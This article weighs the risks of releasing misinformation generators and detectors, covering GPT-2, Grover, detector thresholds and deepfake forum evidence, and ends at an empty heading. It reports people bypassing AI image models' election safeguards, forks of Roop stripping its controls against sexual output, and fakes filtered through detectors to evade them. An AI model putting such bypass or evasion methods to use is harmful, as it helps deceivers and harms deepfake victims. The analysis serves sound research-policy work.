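# Releasing research tools that generate or detect misinformation: oversight, licences and safeguards

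## What is released, and how could it be misused?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. "Disinformation" is a narrower term, used where the intent to deceive matters. Computer scientists study misinformation mostly by building generators and detectors. Generators are models or procedures that produce fake or manipulated content, and detectors estimate whether a piece of content is fake, manipulated or machine-made. Both need datasets of real and fake examples. When researchers publish a paper, they usually publish some of this material with it. Each published item, whether code, data, a set of annotations or a trained model, is called an artefact.

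Other researchers need the released artefacts to check the results and improve on them, but people who want to deceive can download them too. Authors, university ethics boards, conferences and lawmakers have therefore developed expectations about who reviews such work, what is released with the paper and on what terms. Judging those expectations requires some idea of how much each artefact would help someone with bad intentions.

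Much of the research concerns manipulated news, meaning news items in which someone has fabricated or altered the text, image, audio or video, or combined genuine parts in a misleading way. For example, a real photograph of a flood with a caption that names the wrong town is manipulated news, even if nobody used software to alter the photograph.

A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered image, recording or video that appears to show a real person or event. The European Union's AI Act defines the term more broadly. In its July 2026 guidelines, the European Commission (2026) interprets the Act's definition as covering realistic objects, places and animals as well as people, including ones that do not exist but plausibly could. Content can qualify even if nobody intended to deceive. Correcting the colours or removing a passer-by will usually not turn a photograph into a deepfake, but substantial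 AI editing of the background of a journalistic image may. Content does not qualify if its foreseeable audience does not expect it to be authentic. An altered photograph in a dataset of labelled fakes might therefore fall outside the definition, but the same file would meet it if reposted as news. The definition excludes text, so even a false rewritten headline is not a deepfake under the Act.

Research is dual-use when it can serve a harmful purpose as well as its intended one. In export control, the term refers to goods with both civilian and military applications. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) define dual use for natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, as "the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts" that their makers developed without harmful intent. They found the export-control sense too narrow because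 it fits only some of the field's projects, and they rejected an earlier definition from within the field, "unintended consequences of research", because it leaves out deliberate misuse.

The definition depends on intent both when someone makes the artefact and when someone reuses it. It excludes unintended harm, such as a translation system that treats men and women differently. It also excludes work whose main use is already harmful, for which Kaffee and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. A generator built to train a detector could therefore count as dual use, but one built for a propaganda office would not, because its main use is harmful. Kaffee and colleagues also count violence as harm, but not sanctions that those in power regard as justified. This distinction is hard to apply to misinformation, because governments also spread it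 and tend to think their own campaigns justified.

### An imagined project, artefact by artefact

Suppose a university team wants a detector for altered news photographs and captions. It collects several thousand published articles, uses AI tools to change something in each picture or caption, and trains a model to tell the changed items from the originals. Real projects are similar. *T-IMPACT* (Singh, Yadav and Singh, 2026) presents a dataset of 9,656 genuine pairs of news image and caption and 89,130 manipulated ones. One original caption advertises a Scottish castle for £2.3 million with a noble title attached. The mildest rewrite only paraphrases it, and the most severe changes the story so that the sale is off. In a photograph of a construction worker, the mild edit adds glasses and the severe one removes the worker.

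The source articles are the genuine news items the team started with. Anyone training a detector needs them, because a model trained only on fakes cannot learn to tell fake news from real. They offer a deceiver little that a search engine would not, though an organised collection of captioned photographs saves time for someone who wants to put false captions on real pictures. Rights and privacy are more immediate problems. The Korean dataset behind *Visual Framing for News Stance Detection via Image Generation* (2026) uses articles that belong to news publishers and name public figures. Its makers anonymised private individuals and require users to apply for access.

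The detector learns from the manipulated items, and researchers can compare detectors fairly only if they test them all on the same items. But these items are also finished misinformation, and someone could strip the label from an altered photograph and post it, or use the whole collection to train a model that makes better forgeries, a risk that *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization* (2026) acknowledges for its own manipulated images.

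Quality control makes this worse by removing the least convincing fakes. In *XPlainVerse*, Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) assembled about 609,000 candidate fakes for a detection benchmark and discarded more than half, because the intended edit was missing or too much else had changed. Ten participants judged the remaining fakes real 44.9% of the time and manipulated 46.1% of the time, but recognised the rejected ones as manipulated 69.7% of the time. The researchers had good reason to filter, because a benchmark of weak fakes would be a poor test of detectors.

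Prompts are the written instructions that specify what a general-purpose AI model should alter and how the result should look. Other researchers need them to check whether the fakes share some quirk of style that a detector might learn instead of real signs of manipulation. Prompts matter more when a team does not train its own generator, because it has no weights to withhold and much of its know-how is in the prompts. For example, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SynCred-Bench*, used a commercial image model, GPT Image 2, to make 600 fake notices, screenshots, receipts and news pages. A deceiver could reuse prompts like these just as easily with newer models. Yang and colleagues recommend that any released prompts carry explicit restrictions and safety warnings.

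Generator code picks what to change, calls the models, discards the failures and repeats the process. Another team would need it to rebuild the dataset in a different language or with newer models. It could also help a deceiver produce false material in volume, though how much would depend on the deceiver's skill. Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021), in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, distinguish people who can do original research, people who can assemble tools from others' work, and people who can only use finished apps. Raw research code mainly helps the second group. Singh and colleagues stress that their release contains no "turnkey interface" for producing deceptive media at scale, so people who depend on apps can't use it unless somebody else builds an interface.

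If the team trains its own generator, it also has weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Other researchers want the weights so they can study the traces the generator leaves and test detectors against it. But anyone who has the weights can run the model in private, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the team cannot take the weights back once they are released. The argument over GPT-2 and Grover, two text generators from 2019, centred on whether to release their weights.

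Annotations are labels and notes that record what changed in each item, where, how one can tell and how much it matters. Twelve annotators wrote explanations for 2,000 of the XPlainVerse fakes, describing the visible signs of manipulation. Researchers need such material to build and test detectors that explain their verdicts, but a forger could use it as a list of mistakes to correct. The T-IMPACT annotations grade how strongly each edit changes the meaning of a story, which might help an editor decide what to check first or a propagandist decide what to post. For now, the automatic grades match human ratings too poorly to help either much. Their rank correlation with those ratings is 0.115, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and even a single human rater reaches only 0.428 against the other two.

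### Why a detector is dual use too

Journalists, fact-checkers and platforms want detectors, as do human-rights groups, who need to stop people from dismissing genuine footage of abuses as fake. But anyone who can query a detector freely can test fakes on it before posting and keep the ones that pass. A developer can also use a published detector to train a better generator. Leibowicz and colleagues call this the detection dilemma: the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can evade it.

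One paper ranks five levels of exposure for detectors, from most to least exposed: a detector whose trained weights are public, one that anyone may query, a published design without weights, a service for approved users, and a detector that one organisation keeps to itself. If detectors were kept secret, most defenders would go without the latest tools and fewer researchers would work on improving them. Even a secret detector performs poorly on kinds of fake that were absent from its training. The paper concludes that no single level of access is best.

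A detector usually gives each item a score and counts the item as fake if the score is above a decision threshold. The true positive rate is the share of fakes it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items.

Yang and colleagues tested detectors on 600 fakes and 450 genuine images. An open-source detector named AI-vs-Real caught 78.7% of the fakes but also flagged 69.1% of the genuine images. When the researchers tightened its threshold until it flagged no more than 5% of genuine images, it caught 2.5% of the fakes. The best commercial detector in the test, Hive AI, caught 75.2% of the fakes and flagged 0.9% of the genuine images. Other researchers need to know a detector's threshold to reproduce figures like these, and newsrooms need it to interpret a result, but a deceiver can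 use it to work out how suspicious a fake can look and still pass.

When fakes are rare, even Hive AI's error rates would produce many false accusations. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 fakes, the detector would catch about 75 of the fakes but also flag about 89 genuine images, so more than half of its alarms would be wrong.

Such errors have already reached the public. In October 2026 Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's AI detector had marked five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who posted them denied this, and Google updated the tool. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) describes writers who say imperfect detection software led to false accusations against them. Both accounts rest partly on the word of the people concerned, and someone who did take a photograph or write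 an essay can find that hard to prove.

An honest mistake of this kind is not dual use in Kaffee and colleagues' sense, because nobody meant harm. It would become dual use if a politician, embarrassed by a genuine photograph, looked for a detector that would flag it as fake and then publicised the result. A bad detector would suit that purpose better than a good one. AI-vs-Real, for example, flagged most of the genuine images it was given at its original threshold. The politician would be seeking what earlier research on deepfakes calls the "liar's dividend". Singh and colleagues, who cite that research in a different context, summarise its finding that uncertainty about what is authentic can itself be politically useful.

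### Three meanings of human oversight

Human oversight is review by people with the power to change the outcome. In this field, it can mean review of the research plan, the data or a detector's output, and a project may have one of these without the others.

An ethics board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, usually reviews the research plan before the work starts. Kaffee and colleagues observe that these boards concentrate on the people being studied and give less attention to effects on society. The approval that Narang and colleagues describe fits this pattern because it covered their annotators and the participants in their user study.

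People check the data while the dataset is being built. Five members of Yang's team checked the candidate images by hand and rejected any that were unreadable or contained private personal information. That is feasible for 600 items. Singh and colleagues had three people rate 500 manipulated items, roughly one in 180, to calibrate the severity grades rather than to screen for harmful content. The three agreed exactly on only 17% of the items.

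After a detector is released, the amount of human judgment applied to its results varies widely when people decide whether to publish, label or remove an item. Leibowicz and colleagues describe uses that range from forensic experts examining a single video of national importance to platforms scanning everything automatically. Yang and colleagues argue that nobody should accuse a source of fabrication on a detector's output alone, and that users should combine it with human review, fact-checking and evidence of where the item came from. Inspecting the image more closely is not enough. When Yang and colleagues showed a mixture of fake and genuine images to 20 university students, individual judgments caught 60.2% of the fakes and wrongly labelled 35.8% of the genuine images as fake. Majority votes among five students improved those figures only to 63.0% and 27.0%.

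The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets a standard for human review of AI-generated text on matters of public interest, which publishers need not label if a human has reviewed it. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance, so a spell-check does not count. By that standard, a signature at the end of an automated process is not review either. The rule concerns published text, but it would work equally well for a detector's results.

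A team can settle much of this before it writes any code. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists whether a model should require human intervention among the first questions for developers, while they are still defining the task. An ethics board that asked this question at that stage would be reviewing how the detector will eventually be used as well as how the annotators are treated.

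## Does releasing a generator help defenders more than attackers?

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of coherent text. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but at first published only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November. This is the best-known example of staged release, which means publishing research outputs in steps, the less risky first, while watching for misuse.

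*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used those nine months. Its staff monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation, and four partner research institutions studied the model. In May OpenAI published texts generated by all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, so that others could train detectors. By November it had found minimal evidence of misuse. It had also lost some control over the outcome, because two master's students at Brown University had published their own copy of GPT-2, partly to show how easy it was to make one.

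In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) argued for releasing their generator, Grover. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news outlet, Grover writes a matching article. Its largest version is the same size as the largest GPT-2, but the team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda websites, readers' average trust rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

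The team still thought release was the safer course. They estimated that building a similar model would cost about $35,000, which many adversaries could afford. They also found that a detector built on Grover was the best at spotting Grover's own articles. It told them from human-written ones with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next best detector. They reasoned that defenders would have little recourse if researchers kept such generators private.

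### What the Grover experiment measured

Zellers and colleagues took 10,000 news articles from April 2019, kept the headlines and other details, and had Grover write new text for them. They added another 10,000 human-written articles from the same month. Of these 20,000 articles, they used 10,000 to train the detectors, 2,000 to tune them and 8,000 to test them. Human and machine articles were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

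The team turned Grover into a detector by adding a small layer that labels an article "human" or "machine" and training the model on the examples. They started from an earlier saved copy of Grover so that the detector and generator would not be identical. They compared it with other detectors, including ones built on GPT-2 and on BERT, a Google language model designed for analysing text.

The comparison between 92% and 73% exaggerates Grover's advantage, because its best detector was more than four times as large as any rival. That detector scored 91.6% against the largest generator, while the best rival in the paper's full results, a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters, scored 70.1%. A Grover detector the same size as that rival scored 79.5%, so matching the sizes removes more than half of the gap.

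The winning detector had also trained on 5,000 articles from the generator it was tested against. With 16 to 256 such articles, accuracy stayed around 50%. It rose to about 78% when the team added articles from a smaller Grover model to the training set. This suggests that a weaker model can help defenders prepare for a stronger one from the same family, which is some of the best evidence for releasing a generator but also an argument for releasing only the weaker one.

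The experiment tested whether detectors could recognise machine-written articles, not whether they could recognise false ones. A detector that did this perfectly would still pass a lie written by a person and flag a true report written by a machine. The test also used equal numbers of human and machine articles, which makes the detector look better than it would if machine articles were rare. If only one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector misclassified both kinds at the same rate, it would raise more than eight false alarms for every machine article it caught.

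The main test also didn't include an adversary who adapts. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point to another experiment in which the Grover team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept the ones that passed. These articles were harder to detect until the team retrained the detector on them. Zellers and colleagues add that this kind of filtering worked poorly for very long texts.

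OpenAI's tests soon cast doubt on the idea that a generator is its own best detector. Solaiman and colleagues built a detector on RoBERTa, a language model that analyses text but is poorly suited to writing it. The detector identified text from the largest GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy and consistently beat detectors built on GPT-2 models of equal capacity. The two teams' percentages are not directly comparable because they used different generators and texts. But the RoBERTa detector needed only examples of GPT-2's output, not its weights, and OpenAI had published such examples six months before it released the largest model.

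Having the weights also lets defenders produce new training samples when attackers change how they generate text. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and a sampling rule determines which of those words it may pick. One RoBERTa detector scored about 99% on text produced under the sampling rule it had trained on and about 50% on text produced without that rule's limits. An attacker with the weights can change the rule in seconds, and defenders who have only a fixed collection of texts cannot produce samples to match. Solaiman and colleagues found that choosing the training samples well partly solves this problem, since a detector trained on text produced under one rule, nucleus sampling, also performed well on text produced under the others.

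Neither team's detector stayed useful for long. In *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2023) tested both on articles by ten newer models. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Grover scored 0.59 and OpenAI's RoBERTa detector 0.68. Of five detectors trained on text from newer models, four scored between 0.93 and 0.97, and the fifth, trained on text from a much weaker generator, scored 0.25. Within four years, Grover's weights had lost most of their usefulness to defenders. By then attackers had little use for them either, because newer models wrote better.

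### Weighing attack against defence

Shevlane and Dafoe propose assessing such releases in advance by asking whether the published knowledge would give more help to people who want to cause harm or to people who want to prevent it. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so a release that fails this test might still be worthwhile overall.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or hearing it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. It largely determines a release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. Publication also helps attackers less if they don't read research or can't apply it. It helps them more if the release contains everything an attack requires, or if they can easily use defensive knowledge, such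 as by studying a detector's design to learn how to evade it.

The people who gain most from a release are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what is released. Code mostly helps people who could not have written it themselves, while model weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

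Defenders gain from a publication if they learn something new from it, or if it leads more people to work on the problem. They also need an effective solution that they can distribute easily. Software security usually meets these conditions. When a researcher reports a flaw in a program, its maker can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically.

Misused AI more often exploits social habits, which are harder to fix than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the habit of recognising people by their voices. Nobody can patch that habit, and few would want to give it up. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research reduces security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

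Whether a release helps defenders more than attackers depends on the artefact. A new text generator gives most attackers little, because they can already download a capable one or use a chatbot. It gives defenders new samples for their detectors, but the improvement doesn't last. Both effects are small unless the generator can do something existing ones can't, such as evade current detectors.

A face-swapping model is more dangerous. The victim may be a private person, and proving that a video was fake does not undo the humiliation. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*, noted that people were already using such tools to harass journalists, and that Face2Face, a system for changing a person's expressions in a video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Its makers had not shared the code. If the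 remaining barrier is engineering effort, releasing a working program adds much more risk than publishing a paper that describes the method.

A detector's threshold is useful to both defenders and attackers. Vykopal and colleagues found that the best threshold for their articles was 0.04 for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and 0.99 for LLMDet. A newsroom that assumed 0.5 for both would probably have missed many machine-written articles with the first and wrongly flagged many human-written ones with the second. A threshold is easy to change, but lowering it to catch more fakes also causes more false alarms. Researchers therefore have good reason to publish the threshold behind a test result, while a platform has good reason to keep its live filter's threshold private.

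Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that before a capability does lasting harm, malicious people must learn that it exists, find a practical way to use it and decide that it is worth the trouble. A capability may have gone unmisused only because nobody has yet completed these steps, so a lack of misuse is weak evidence that it is safe. Easier access is also hard to reverse, which they call the "access ratchet". Even publicity can help attackers, since a researcher who warns journalists about voice cloning may give a fraudster the idea, though the same warning may persuade telephone companies to prepare.

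Biologists had faced similar decisions earlier. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make mice infertile accidentally created a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated animals. Their work raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way, and in 2004 the United States set up an expert board to advise on such research. In biology, people can also reduce the danger before and after publication. Funders can decline to support a risky project, and vaccination can limit the damage. Similarly, a team studying misinformation could choose a less risky way to study the same question, and schools could teach people to check sources.

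Secrecy is easier to justify in biology than in misinformation research, because a dangerous virus could kill far more people than a false news article is likely to. But a virus is difficult to make even with instructions, whereas anyone can copy a generator's weights.

### Openness, withholding and partial release

Vykopal and colleagues defend openness with a motto from security engineering, "security through obscurity is NOT security". They asked ten language models to write news articles supporting 20 false narratives, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and published the resulting 1,200 texts along with their code. Anyone could have produced a similar collection for about $10, and the models' safeguards would have done little to stop them. Human raters checked the answers of seven of the models and found that five, including Vicuna and GPT-3 Davinci, refused none of the 120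 requests each received. Falcon refused the most, 35. Vykopal and colleagues also argue that experts and the public have a right to know what widely used tools can do.

The $10 estimate is a convincing defence of publishing those texts, because the models that wrote them were already available. It would not justify releasing a generator with a new ability for which attackers have no cheap substitute. The motto is also weaker outside software, where exposing a problem does not usually get it fixed quickly. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that releasing Grover helped defenders, but replied that "releasing models enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable".

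Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, argues for withholding some research. He assumes that some people will always exploit whatever is technically possible. Many of them lack the skill or patience to rebuild a system from a paper, but each further artefact released makes the job easier, and a finished product requires almost no skill. Hagendorff calls this trend "deskilling". It makes caution attractive, especially since a team can't recall its weights once it has published them.

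But withholding a generator works only until someone else publishes a similar one. The physicist Leo Szilard was still debating whether to reveal his work on the nuclear chain reaction when scientists in France published a similar discovery. The Brown students likewise published a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn that secrecy could leave a few research groups in control of how the technology develops. A small fact-checking organisation does not have the staff to build and study its own generators, though a large platform may.

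Ovadya and Whittlestone set out a range of choices about what to release, when and to whom, but do not recommend a particular policy. A team might publish its paper and samples immediately, offer the weights to approved researchers, and make the weights public only after a set period or once another group has released something equivalent. This could give defenders much of what they need before attackers get the complete system.

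GPT-2 is the main test of that approach, and its results are hard to interpret. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI could monitor public forums but not intelligence services or sophisticated criminal groups. It is also impossible to tell whether the delay prevented misuse or whether few people wanted to misuse the model. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. That delay gives the software's maker time to finish a repair, but nobody was preparing a comparable repair for GPT-2.

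Still, researchers used the delay to build and test detectors. A delay is easier to justify when someone has work to finish before it ends, and a team planning a staged release could decide in advance what that work is. If the team only waits, the eventual release will be about as risky as an immediate one, unless others have caught up in the meantime.

### Whether new samples restore a detector's accuracy

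The defensive case for releasing generators assumes that detectors improve when they train on recent fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with material that had circulated. The researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious during 2024 on social media or on TrueMedia.org, a free checking service. Seven people labelled each item as real or fake, using original sources, fact-checks and visible signs of manipulation, and discarded items they could not settle.

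On the new material, the average AUC of published open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the older datasets their makers had used to test them. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so these drops removed almost all of the detectors' ability to tell real from fake. Chandra and colleagues then retrained the detectors on 60% of the new material and tested them on the rest. The table shows the AUC of the best retrained detector and the best commercial detector in each medium.

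| Medium | Detector | Older test data | 2024 material | After retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | P3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Retraining on new samples restored much of the lost performance for audio, some of it for video and less for images, where the retraining set had fewer than 1,200 items. The audio figures are probably too high. When the sources did not settle whether a recording was fake, the labellers labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors did, so the labels partly reflect what such detectors can already recognise. The retrained detectors were also tested on fakes from the same year as their training material, so the results don't show how they would perform on fakes from the next year.

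Some of the improvement clearly came from training on newer kinds of fake. Before retraining, two of the video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator. Retraining reduced that gap to 5.4%. But videos in which only some of the faces were fake remained difficult, and retrained audio detectors were still 17.94% less accurate on clips with background music, which a deceiver can add without a new generator.

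The 2024 samples came from fakes already in circulation, so nobody had to release a generator to supply them. Commercial detectors can also recognise the output of generators whose weights are not public. For example, Hive AI recognised most of the GPT Image 2 fakes in tests by Yang and colleagues. These results weaken the claim that defenders need the weights, but access to a generator can still help them. Fakes in circulation have often done harm before anyone collects them, and Chandra and colleagues say their collection is too small for large-scale training. A team with access to a generator can produce thousands of samples in advance, and it could share them without sharing the generator.

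Owning a generator does not automatically make someone good at detection. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). This does not contradict the Grover experiment, because Zellers and colleagues had specially trained Grover as a detector.

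Labels added when content is created could make detection easier without new training, but only if someone checks for them. California now requires digital labels in AI-generated images, but Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not look for them.

### How much an academic generator still adds

When OpenAI and the Grover team decided how to release their generators in 2019, few people could generate a convincing fake article without help from a research laboratory. Commercial services now generate text and images for anyone, so the added risk of releasing an academic generator depends partly on how often those services refuse to produce misinformation.

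The Brennan Center's 2026 work suggests that popular AI models often do not refuse requests for false election images. Norden and Harris (2026) report in *The Second AI Election* that testers could easily bypass the election safeguards of six popular models. The center repeated its tests on six image generators in October, shortly before the US midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) found real safety improvements at only one company, as they report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*. The same chatbots were more careful with text. Ahmed reports that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories.

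In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, testing four popular image tools for its report *Fake Image Factories*, was already able to obtain election disinformation in 41% of tests. Later the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen public figures at a protest and found what the Columbia Journalism Review calls a "patchwork of restrictions". The two sets of tests used different prompts and tools, so they can't establish a trend, but in each a determined user could have found a service that would produce the requested content.

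A typical academic generator adds little for someone who wants a fake photograph of a polling station. Commercial tools are easier to use, and deceivers may not be limited by a shortage of fakes anyway. By 26 October 2026, the news-rating company NewsGuard had counted 432 appearances of just 32 false claims about the midterms across 12 platforms, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The count includes claims that may have had nothing to do with AI, but it suggests that repeating an old falsehood is often enough.

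An academic generator could add more capability for people whom a company would have blocked. Greene and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI rejected over 250,000 requests for images of the main parties' candidates in the month before the 2024 US election. Some of those users may have tried another service, but a company that discovers abuse can close accounts and tighten its filters, which a university team cannot do once it has published its model's weights. A fair estimate of marginal risk should therefore compare released weights with other models that people can download and run privately, as well as with commercial services.

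By that comparison, releasing a generator of English-language news text still adds little risk. Vicuna, one of the five models that refused no requests in 2023, was available to download. The comparison is less reassuring for research with a narrower purpose. Commercial services may offer no equivalent to a method for training fakes to defeat a particular detector, or to a program that convincingly alters one face in a crowded video. The tests of commercial services are almost no help in judging the danger of such tools, because they did not measure those abilities.

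Assessing marginal risk can also be misleading when each team considers only its own paper. Each may be right that its paper adds little risk, even though the papers together make a harmful capability available. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "slow drip problem". Shevlane and Dafoe propose that researchers set aside the argument that someone else will soon publish the same thing, and instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

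If universities all adopted the same policy, it would now change little for general text and image generators, because companies would continue to offer theirs. It could make a real difference to methods that come mainly from academic research. If universities released the samples needed to train detectors but withheld the code for evading detection, attackers would have to develop that code themselves, and many lack the skill.

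## Has released research been misused?

People have misused released research, and the clearest evidence comes from sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. Many people who make them discuss their tools on public forums, so researchers can see which programs they recommend and where those programs came from. Evidence that released research has been used to write fake news is much harder to find, because propagandists have little reason to discuss their tools in public.

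### Academic code on a deepfake forum

MrDeepFakes was the largest open website for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025. Visitors could watch videos, commission new ones and get technical help. In *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the site's buyers and sellers, the people its videos depicted, and its members' advice on making deepfakes. They collected text and metadata, but no images or videos, from its public pages in October and November 2023, when it hosted about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total.

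To trace the software, Han and colleagues extracted 936 links to GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The links led to 141 repositories, or project folders. The researchers checked by hand what each one did, whether it permitted sexual content, whether it was linked to an academic paper, and whether it was a fork, meaning a copy that someone can modify separately from the original. Sixty of the repositories were tied to 43 papers, and forum members had mentioned those sixty more than 400 times. Thirteen of the papers came from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Six had appeared in 2023, the year of the study, so some members were keeping up with new research.

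A link does not prove that anyone used the code to make a deepfake. The oldest paper, from 2001, is about matching the colours of two images, and two of the six from 2023 are about transcribing speech. The sixty repositories also include forks, and one face-swapping program, DeepFaceLab, accounted for 203 links, apparently about half of the mentions. The links therefore do not show that 43 research teams each made a real contribution to abuse. The papers that Han and colleagues give as examples come from computer vision, graphics and speech research, so they are weak evidence of the danger of releasing a detector or a dataset of altered news photographs.

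The evidence about DeepFaceLab is stronger. Han and colleagues report that members made most of the site's videos with it or with another open-source program, FaceSwap. DeepFaceLab's creator appeared to be an active member of the forum, with a "Developer" badge. Several of the creator's co-authors on the paper describing the program also appeared to be members, with roles including administrator, staff member and verified creator of videos.

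That paper came out as a preprint in 2020 and in a peer-reviewed journal in 2023. Both versions said that visual-effects artists were the program's main users, and neither directly addressed sexual imagery. The paper acknowledged that people could use deepfakes for misinformation and harassment, but argued that suppressing publication would not stop the technology's development. GitHub disabled the program's repository in August 2024 for violating its terms of service.

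The DeepFaceLab paper describes a "responsibility to publish DeepFaceLab to the academia community formally", which suggests that the program was in circulation before the paper. This differs from the usual picture, in which academic work is published and then misused. A journal or ethics board could have objected to the paper, but by then it could not have recalled the software.

Han and colleagues also found that copies of a tool often bypassed its safeguards. Roop, a face-swapping program that needs few pictures of its target, included controls against sexual output. Of the nine forks of Roop that forum members had linked to, seven circumvented those controls. The proportion among all copies of Roop may be lower, because members of a sexual deepfake forum would be more likely to link to versions that allowed sexual output. But once someone shares a working copy without the safeguard, everyone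 else can download it.

Han and colleagues advise researchers to think about how they distribute their work, without suppressing their findings. They also recommend testing and improving existing ways of keeping AI models to their intended behaviour, and building in safeguards before release where possible. They call this "target hardening", which means making abuse more difficult without expecting to prevent it altogether. Their main example is Google's 2022 ban on deepfake training in Colab, a service that gives people access to computing power. Forum members soon shared ways around the ban, but some continued to report interruptions, and others faced the cost of buying their own hardware. From such anecdotes, Han and colleagues conclude that restrictions may turn away people with less skill or money. This applies only partly to researchers, because they don't keep the control over released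 code that Google had over its computers.

### Downloadable models of real people

Experienced members of MrDeepFakes recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a person's face for a convincing video. Newer image generators need far fewer pictures. Anyone with a general image generator's weights can train a small add-on, called a LoRA, that lets it depict a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that some people made these add-ons with as few as 20 photographs.

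Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image generators. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The tag was misleading in some cases, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a separate sample from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, the researchers identified about 2,000 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women. None of the model descriptions they examined mentioned consent.

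For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models, so they could not tell how many people had used them to make sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag such as "nude". Tags probably understate the problem, because Civitai's ban on sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders reason to avoid such tags.

Most of these models were adaptations of generators released by companies, chiefly Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons on Civitai were designed to depict identifiable people. Within a few months, other people had used these general-purpose generators to produce large numbers of models for a purpose the companies had not advertised. A university that released a similarly capable generator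 would face the same risk.

Later evidence links openly released generators to sexual deepfakes. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 24,105 sexual deepfakes from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, between late January and early March 2026. They used Hive AI's commercial detector to estimate which generator had made each item. It attributed 42% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 67% of the videos to Wan, another generator with downloadable weights. These figures are estimates, and the researchers left out partly altered real photographs because the detector often misclassified them as genuine.

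Cui and colleagues found that 56% of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with less than 5% in earlier studies. The difference is partly due to where the researchers looked, since MrDeepFakes officially allowed only celebrities and the 4chan board had no such rule. The tools had also changed. Some now needed only one photograph, so they could be used on most private individuals, few of whom have thousands of suitable pictures online.

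### What happened after the bans

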